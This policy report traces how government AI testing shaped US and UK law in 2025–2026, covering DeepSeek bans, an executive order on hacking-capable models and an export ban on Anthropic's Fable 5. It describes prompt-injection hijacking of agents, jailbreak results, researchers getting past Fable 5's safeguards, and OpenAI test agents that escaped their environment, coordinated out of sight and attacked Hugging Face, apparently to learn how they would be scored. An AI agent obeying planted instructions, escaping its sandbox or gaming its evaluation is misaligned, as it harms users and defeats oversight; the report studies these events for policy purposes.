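An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding an instruction in something it reads, such as an email that tells it to forward the user's passwords. In the most striking security result, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those running on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio does not show how often agents were hijacked, because 12 per cent against 1 per cent would give the same ratio as 60 per cent against 5 per cent.

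CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the US models.

To measure censorship, CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models did. That autumn, CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, with a larger set of questions. Its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but 7 per cent when they were in English.

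In the cost comparison, GPT-5-mini was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a task.

### Criticism of the report

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI, however, called the results preliminary, acknowledged that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and did not claim that any model was better in general, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

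Hartford, who tells his readers that he makes uncensored AI models, called the report a "political hit piece" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. His main complaint was that CAISI had blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app and its downloadable models. He agreed that sending sensitive data to servers in China is a real risk, but a model on the user's own computer sends nothing to DeepSeek. Yet in the same report, CAISI warned of national security risks and counted downloads, which had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Hartford also pointed out that CAISI had presented no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors.

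He was right about the data, but hijacking doesn't require any data to go to China. If a company runs DeepSeek on its own machines and lets it read incoming email, any criminal who can email the company can try to hijack the model.

Hartford also objected that CAISI had left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which generally have fewer safeguards than closed ones. This is only partly fair, because the comparison included gpt-oss, an open-weight model. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on three of the five benchmarks in the table, though Lutnick's announcement gave little sign of this. The objection is stronger for hijacking, because NIST published only the comparison with "U.S. frontier models". Later evidence makes openness a doubtful explanation for DeepSeek's weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight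 model from another Chinese company. That result also counts against Lutnick's generalisation about foreign AI.

The private benchmarks are harder to judge. Hartford complained that outsiders could not reproduce the results. The best answer to him is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's set, which included private tests, it resembled GPT-5, then about eight months old. A developer can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but not on questions the developer has never seen. CAISI also said it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results. Outsiders still cannot check the private scores.

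### The bans, from February to December

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, announced the first bill on 6 February 2025, less than three weeks after R1 came out. It would have kept DeepSeek off federal employees' government devices. *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices* (Brown, 2025) compared it with the existing ban on TikTok. The sponsors relied on new research that they said tied DeepSeek's code directly to the Chinese Communist Party (Office of Representative Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek*, 2025). The U.S. House's official record of the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) lists 12 Democrats and 6 Republicans as sponsors.

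In May, Senators Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen proposed to bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek's app in their government work. The U.S. Senate's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025) also covered successors to the app from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that funds DeepSeek. The bill would have given the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a year to report on the threat from AI platforms in hostile countries, but the ban did not depend on the findings. The report was to cover censorship, propaganda, evasion of US controls on chip exports, and what happened to Americans' data, but not how well the models worked or how easily someone could hijack them.

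The No Adversarial AI Act followed in late June. According to *Defending Against DeepSeek* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, the act would have banned federal agencies from using AI tools from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that appeared on a public list, with exceptions for purposes such as research.

The proposals that became law were part of the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version by 26 votes to 1 on 9 July, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1628 of the Senate bill prohibited the use of certain foreign-developed AI, according to Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the Fiscal Year 2026* House and Senate defence bills. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own annual bill by 15 votes to 2 on 15 July, according to the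 Office of Senator Warner's *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025).

The U.S. House committee's defence bill, the *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), had sections on Chinese-controlled computers and printers, foreign-owned online tutoring and solar panels. None of its section headings on the Defense Department mentioned DeepSeek or Chinese AI models. The House passed its bill by 231 votes to 196 on 10 September, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025).

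CAISI published its report on 30 September. Nine days later the Senate passed the defence bill, which included the intelligence bill, as the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Cotton, Warner Statements on Senate Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025) records. The combined act became law on 18 December.

| Date in 2025 | Text | Whom it would bind | What it would ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | House bill | Federal employees, on government devices | DeepSeek |
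| May | Cassidy–Rosen bill | Federal contractors | DeepSeek's app and its successors |
| June | No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | AI on a list of tools from four countries |
| July | Senate defence bill, section 1628 | Defense Department | Certain foreign-developed AI |
| December | Defence act, section 1532 | Defense Department and its contractors | All AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and related firms |
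| December | Defence act, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies and their contractors | DeepSeek's app and its successors |

### What the two sections require

AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the wording of the broader ban. The Secretary of Defense had 30 days to have "covered artificial intelligence" removed from the department's systems and devices, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The term covers any AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports or in which it has at least a 20 per cent stake. It also covers successors to that AI. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, intelligence operations and essential missions.

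The section is much weaker against other Chinese companies. It only requires the secretary to consider issuing guidance against AI that he has determined to be a national security risk and whose maker is based in a hostile country, controlled by one, or on certain government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) therefore overstates section 1532 by describing it as a general ban on AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

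Section 6604 gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing DeepSeek's app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, those standards must allow exceptions for national security and research.

Neither section contains a test score or an exemption for safer DeepSeek models. The ban would still keep a future DeepSeek model that nobody could hijack off Pentagon computers, but it would not cover an easily hijacked model from a Texas company.

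CAISI's evaluation matches section 6604 least, because CAISI tested downloaded models and the section bans the app. Fear about data is enough to explain a ban on an app that sends text to China. It is a weaker reason for section 1532, which also bans copies that run entirely on the Pentagon's own machines. CAISI's hijacking results would be a good argument for that wider ban.

### Did the report affect the wording?

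The chronology makes it doubtful that CAISI influenced even the wider scope of section 1532, the most likely place to find its influence. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026) marks the provisions that were missing from both the House and Senate drafts, and section 1532 is not among them. It clearly derives from section 1628 of the Senate bill, which already covered foreign AI in general rather than an app. The emphasis on High Flyer goes back at least to the Cassidy–Rosen bill in May.

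CAISI could have briefed Senate staff privately before it published, which would weaken the timing check. But it cannot have given them most of its comparisons by July, because GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 came out in August. At most it could have shared early results for R1 and R1-0528.

There were also other reasons for a ban. By July, Australia, South Korea, Italy, Taiwan, the Netherlands, the US Navy and NASA had all banned government use of DeepSeek or issued similar warnings, according to FDD. A House committee on China had called the company a "profound threat". Congress also had a precedent, as LawAI points out, in the defence bill for 2019, which banned Huawei and ZTE equipment from government use. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, reads both DeepSeek sections as part of a wider effort to separate American technology from China's. The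 same act restricts American investment in Chinese AI and the Pentagon's purchases of batteries with Chinese links.

In July 2025, by contrast, the Czech cybersecurity agency published a technical analysis of the risk that worried its government. The analysis found that DeepSeek "almost certainly" collected and stored users' chats and device details, and the agency warned that Chinese law could force the company to hand them over. The government immediately banned DeepSeek from its devices. The agency had studied how the company handles data, though, rather than what its model can do.

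### Who cited the tests

LaHood told Axios that he hoped CAISI's report would "encourage more bipartisan support" for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and for future laws against harmful foreign AI. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* suggested that the report could strengthen the case of members of Congress who were already hostile to China. LaHood had introduced his bill almost eight months earlier, so his use of the report was symbolic: he was using it to win votes for a decision he had already made. His bill covered the whole federal government, unlike the narrower defence provisions that passed.

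The clearest congressional reference to the tests came after the ban. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He cited both the 2025 report and the V4 Pro evaluation, and credited CAISI with helping researchers and businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". He was defending CAISI's freedom to publish and did not ask for a ban. His letter is some evidence of conceptual use, because he treated Chinese models as a software security problem and not only as a channel for data. It can't show that senators thought this way when they drafted the ban a year earlier.

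This evidence suggests that legislators probably did not use the evaluation directly for section 1532, and there is no good sign that they did for section 6604. The report may have reassured some members before the final votes, but the bans already had broad support, and a defence bill passes or fails for much larger reasons. The alarm over DeepSeek that began in January probably led to both the evaluation and the bans. It moved legislators to write bills and helps explain why the White House told CAISI to test Chinese models.

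Some documents could overturn this verdict. If the July version of section 1628 left out DeepSeek's downloadable models, and negotiators added them in the autumn after seeing CAISI's hijacking results, that would be direct use. For section 6604, it matters whether the ban was already in the bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved on 15 July. The committee's report on that bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), is dated 29 July, too early to cite CAISI's results. A reference to CAISI in the negotiators' later explanatory statement would be stronger evidence, particularly if it gave the tests as the reason for a change in the text. Emails between CAISI and committee staff from the spring of 2025 would be stronger still.

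### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI continued to test Chinese models after the ban, and some of its conclusions changed. Its evaluation of V4 Pro used item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sit different exams. CAISI gives each model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

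1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

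The cost comparison had meanwhile turned in DeepSeek's favour. V4 Pro was cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that CAISI considered most comparable. Its cost ranged from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. A law based on the 2025 cost finding would have lost its justification within eight months.

In July 2026, GLM-5.2 withstood hijacking better than the other open-weight models that CAISI tested, but not as well as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

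No binding rule is known to have come from any of these later reports. Under Section 1532, the Secretary of Defense could rely on CAISI's results when deciding whether Z.ai or another Chinese company poses a risk. But the section doesn't require him to look at any test, and he may consider the matter and issue nothing. According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. Test results could therefore affect which models civilian agencies use, even without a new act of Congress.

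## 2026: Mythos, the US executive order and Congress

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up secret government tests of how well new models can hack, though developers don't have to take part. One company's announcement about its own model probably did more to prompt the order than any government test. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a binding export ban on a developer, following a report by researchers at Amazon. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached the full House.

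### Mythos and the May agreements

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was so good at hacking. AISI's tests that month confirmed its hacking ability. Withholding a finished product costs a company sales, which made Anthropic's warning easier to believe.

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released.

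CAISI had published only a handful of its model evaluations. A member of Congress who wanted to know how dangerous American models had become could read its 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both long out of date, and some newer ones on Chinese models. CAISI had shared most of what it learned only with developers and officials.

CAISI was also losing influence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

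The list of CAISI's work on NIST's website includes evaluations of three Chinese models published after the June instruction, but none of an American model.

### The draft that Trump dropped

Trump was due to sign an order on AI security on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. He said the draft could have hurt American competitiveness. His former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

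The administration was divided. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* cites a source who said some people involved wanted compulsory testing. Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, wanted the order to rule out mandatory licences. They got that clause, and Sacks also secured a voluntary scheme and a shorter review period.

The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other organisations received it. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the final order allows 30. Under AISI's published timetable, 30 days would be enough for automated tests and a closer look at worrying results, but only 90 days would comfortably have allowed full expert red-teaming.

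BGR found only one other notable change, a requirement that NIST's director work through the Commerce Secretary. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the two texts were nearly the same.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Its third section, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process for a new model:

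1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners".
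4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

This is an evaluation-based trigger, because a model's status depends on a test result. But the status creates no duty for the developer, who can skip the process and still release the model. The order gives duties to federal agencies, which had 60 days to develop the benchmark and design a framework for working with companies. It also tells CISA to help state governments, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

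The agencies can update the benchmark without new legislation, as the European Commission can with its computing threshold. But the order mentions only hacking, so the ability to help a novice recover a virus would not qualify a model, even if AISI or CAISI had found it.

Under the clause that Sacks and Baasch wanted, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban on licensing, because officials cannot use this section of the order as a legal basis for licences but keep any powers they have under other laws.

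### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for companies by the early-August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The framework is unclassified, but the White House does not plan to publish it and will share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

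*Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people who attended briefings. A covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define either condition. If this is accurate, officials have a lot of discretion, and a benchmark score alone may not determine whether a model is covered. Government staff are to keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who uses them. Officials from several offices will do the reviews.

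The framework leaves out open models, although AISI had found that the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

The usual reasons for keeping test questions private apply to the benchmark, but the case for keeping the rules for companies secret is less clear. On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the benchmark. In its *Complaint* (2026), Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme without seeing its terms, and that courts cannot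 review decisions they cannot identify.

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could share newly discovered software flaws, and the White House launched one, called GOLD EAGLE, in July. Companies that contribute rely on a 2015 law to protect them from lawsuits. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. Congress therefore had to decide whether to extend legal protection for a programme whose participants and terms the White House had not disclosed.

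Classification also limits how legislators can use test results. Intelligence committee members briefed in secret can't cite the results to answer a colleague who calls the danger exaggerated. Voters and outside researchers can't check them. Classification also makes it harder to trace how testing influences law, because a clause based on a secret result would seem to come from general concern.

The executive order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers when they think it appropriate. In the letter defending CAISI that his office published in June, Senator Budd also asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

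### Did tests or Anthropic's announcement prompt the order?

The order names neither Mythos nor CAISI, and it cites no test result. It mentions NIST once, as a body the agencies should consult through the Commerce Secretary. But outside accounts generally connect the order with Anthropic. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* reports that officials drafted it after concern about the hacking abilities of the company's models. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway (2026), traces it to the April announcement and the decision not to release Mythos.

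Anthropic also worked with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach in the order, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026). Those talks must have begun in late April, soon after the Mythos announcement. They involved the Treasury, the White House's cyber and science offices, CAISI and national security agencies.

Both the announcement and AISI's test came before the draft of 21 May, so either could have influenced it. The order's focus on hacking fits Mythos well. An order based on all of CAISI's work would probably also have covered biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI studies too. But the focus on hacking doesn't show whose evidence about Mythos mattered, because Anthropic and AISI described the same ability.

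Anthropic's disclosure is a more likely cause than government testing. Even if no government had tested Mythos, officials would still have faced a leading developer that considered its own product too dangerous to sell. If Anthropic had said nothing, CAISI or AISI might have discovered the ability under their agreements with the company. But officials would then have had to take a confidential test result seriously without public alarm, when the White House had just removed one CAISI director and was about to stop the centre from publishing.

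AISI's test may still have helped to persuade officials who suspected Anthropic of advertising, which would be conceptual use. CAISI may also have tested Mythos and briefed the White House privately. However, if CAISI's findings had impressed the White House, the order would probably have given CAISI a leading role. Instead, it put the NSA in charge of the threshold, and some officials complained that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work, according to the *Journal* article that Gizmodo summarised.

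### The export ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Protect Democracy says the company had ninety minutes to comply, and points out that the government had never before used the export power behind the order to control access to an AI model.

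Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the way the company had responded to the problem.

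By Anthropic's account, a test result led to a binding order within days, far faster than in any of the older cases. But the testers worked for Amazon. CAISI also seems to have tested the model days before the ban, but Transformer concluded that CAISI's results had little influence. It attributed the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

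The ban's terms also had little to do with the finding, because they restricted access by nationality, although a trick for getting past safeguards works for anyone who knows it. The mismatch probably arose because officials used export controls, which govern what foreigners may receive. A power to require repairs to a model's safeguards would have suited the problem much better.

CAISI played a clearer part in ending the ban. Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to the company. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported.

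This may be a case of direct use in which a government test helped remove a binding rule. The evidence is thin because the description of CAISI's verdict comes from the company that benefited from it. Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the Commerce Department to restore access, and they might have succeeded whatever CAISI found.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department never published its order, so members of Congress had to judge it with little information. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, called it "pretty extreme" and said he had not seen a full justification. Bennie Thompson, a Democrat from Mississippi, objected that political appointees were making such decisions instead of experts. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, accepted that the security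 concern was real but warned against cutting off American defenders, according to Digital Health Insights.

### The bills in Congress

The bill that would do most for government testing is H.R. 9363, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would establish CAISI in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. No statute currently sets out the centre's duties, so a Commerce Secretary could close or reorganise it. The House Science Committee voted unanimously for the bill on 25 June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer. A Senate bill, S. 3952, partly overlaps with H.R. 9363.

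Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). House rules also capped what the bill could authorise at $20 million. The bill orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers. Some legislators have discussed moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety.

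In Roll Call's account of the meeting, members discussed CAISI's budget and staff but no test results. H.R. 9363 would make future tests more secure but would not require developers to submit models. No test results are known to have prompted the bill.

Other proposals would put duties on companies.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress by mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year | House Science Committee approved it in June |
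| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Require developers to disclose safety information, report incidents and have outside audits | Out of committee |
| House shutdown bill | Let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Sponsors announced it in July |
| Great American AI Act | Require developers to have a licensed auditor, and override many state AI laws | Discussion draft |

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) singles out a measure on audits and incident reports, which appears to be the FRONTIER Act. The act's duties are closer to those in California's SB 53 than to anything in a CAISI evaluation. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte drafted with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would make CAISI license and supervise private auditors. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats thought the draft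 overrode too many state laws, which left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have therefore tried to pass parts of it separately.

Legislators have used government test results most directly in questioning the administration. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Khanna (2026) quoted the joint AISI and CAISI evaluation, which found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop and carry out cyberattacks. He asked how the Commerce Department planned to prevent incidents with future Chinese models and why CAISI had stopped publishing results on Chinese propaganda. He did not propose a rule in response to the findings.

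### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and found that some 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded in August that the agents seem to have been mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score the evaluation. On 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page report, in which it promised tighter limits on internet access, isolated test environments and better monitoring.

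Members of the House responded quickly, announcing the shutdown bill by 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). The bill's timing and main power suggest that the break-in prompted it. No government test helped discover the danger. A company's agents caused the harm during the company's own evaluation, and much of the public evidence came from that company and the investigators it had chosen.

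The break-in also exposed a gap in the June order. Its review takes place up to 30 days before outside partners get a model, and Axios reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked while OpenAI was still testing them. A review at the end of development can't prevent harm that occurs earlier, so a law responding to this incident would need rules for companies' internal testing. Protect Democracy complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether the secret framework covered this kind of failure.

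Unlike the Chatsworth train collision, the break-in killed nobody and came when Congress had no bill on the subject close to passing. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until "some scary thing happens" and legislators suddenly want to strengthen CAISI.

### Should testing be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory testing is that the riskiest developer may be the one that refuses to volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that the June scheme could leave gaps if major developers stay out, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find a danger. It suggests that Congress consider whether to require tests before release, and notes that one bill, H.R. 6356, would require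 them for certain models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence instead of "institutional faith".

Even after the export ban, Anthropic called for more regulation, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic would benefit if its competitors had to follow the same rules, and a leading developer can afford compliance more easily than a small one. Its proposal would still have been better than an unexplained order that took effect immediately.

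Such a process would need an agreed way to judge test results. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic is right that many models could do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do, the researchers' technique would score low on the first measure. But the companies drafting the scale have an interest in a high threshold for government action. One of them, Microsoft, has also accepted testing by CAISI under a voluntary agreement.

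Opponents worry about delay and about what officials might do with the power to approve products. Each extra week of review postpones sales and gives Chinese competitors time to catch up. Trump's order promises not to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. Cooksey described another industry fear, that a voluntary system will become mandatory. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) similarly called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the large institutional structure behind it.

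The export ban gave this fear some support. Companies that saw a competitor lose its product within ninety minutes may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) observed that the administration had said it was not creating a licensing regime and then moved to create one. According to Protect Democracy, OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners that the government had vetted.

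But the ban is a weak argument against a testing law. The government stopped two models without such a law, using a power that Congress had not designed for AI. A statute could set time limits, require reasons and let companies appeal, which would restrain officials as well as developers. The objection that compulsory testing would delay releases is stronger, particularly if testers are short of staff. CAISI would need much more than $20 million a year to examine every major model promptly.

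### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies promised to improve their own safety controls and pay outsiders to check those controls. In the June order, the government had instead invited companies to let it test their models before release.

On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors could uncover problems that a short government test would miss, such as the poorly isolated test environment at OpenAI. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, and because the accord is voluntary, the government has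 no clear way to penalize a company that misses the deadline.

The accord came after the Hugging Face break-in, and its commitments include controls that might have prevented it, so the break-in is a plausible influence. The connection with CAISI's evaluations is weaker, because they mostly measure what models can do, while the commitments concern how companies manage themselves. Minimum standards for those internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for the companies to hire their auditors.

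## 2024 to 2026: Britain tests models without a frontier AI law

When AISI opened, ministers had not said what it would have to find before they legislated. Rishi Sunak's government partly answered this in February 2024, in its response to a public consultation on AI regulation. It accepted that every country would eventually need AI laws, once governments understood the risks better, and set conditions for binding rules on the most capable models. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and ministers would need a remedy aimed at the specific risk. They would also have to doubt that all the companies would keep their voluntary promises, conclude that current legal powers could not deal with the danger, and be confident that a new law would not unduly harm innovation and competition.

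These conditions are more specific than anything in Sunak's 2023 speech, but none of them is defined by a test result. By December 2025 AISI had shown that jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of every system it tested, but a minister could still reply that the safeguards were good enough for models of that strength. The condition about innovation gives ministers even more discretion, because it concerns a law's effects on the economy, which nobody can measure by testing a model.

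### The promised bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The promise did not depend on further study. On 17 July, the government said in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out its plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation for these companies. The accompanying list of bills included none on AI.

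For several months a law still seemed likely. In May the House of Commons science committee had urged the next government to "stand ready to legislate quickly" if regulators turned out to lack the necessary powers, as Computer Weekly reported. Labour's reply went further than the committee had asked. According to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult shortly on binding rules for the leading developers and on giving AISI a basis in statute. Press reports described a bill that would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative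 Strategy for AI Right*.

Ministers then postponed the bill twice. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it to stay in step with the new Trump administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year, so that ministers could write a broader bill that also covered copyright. Neither reason concerned AISI's findings. The promised consultation had still not appeared that summer, but on 8 July, when an MP asked about compulsory testing, the junior technology minister Feryal Clark replied that the government "will bring forward AI legislation". The exchange appears in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

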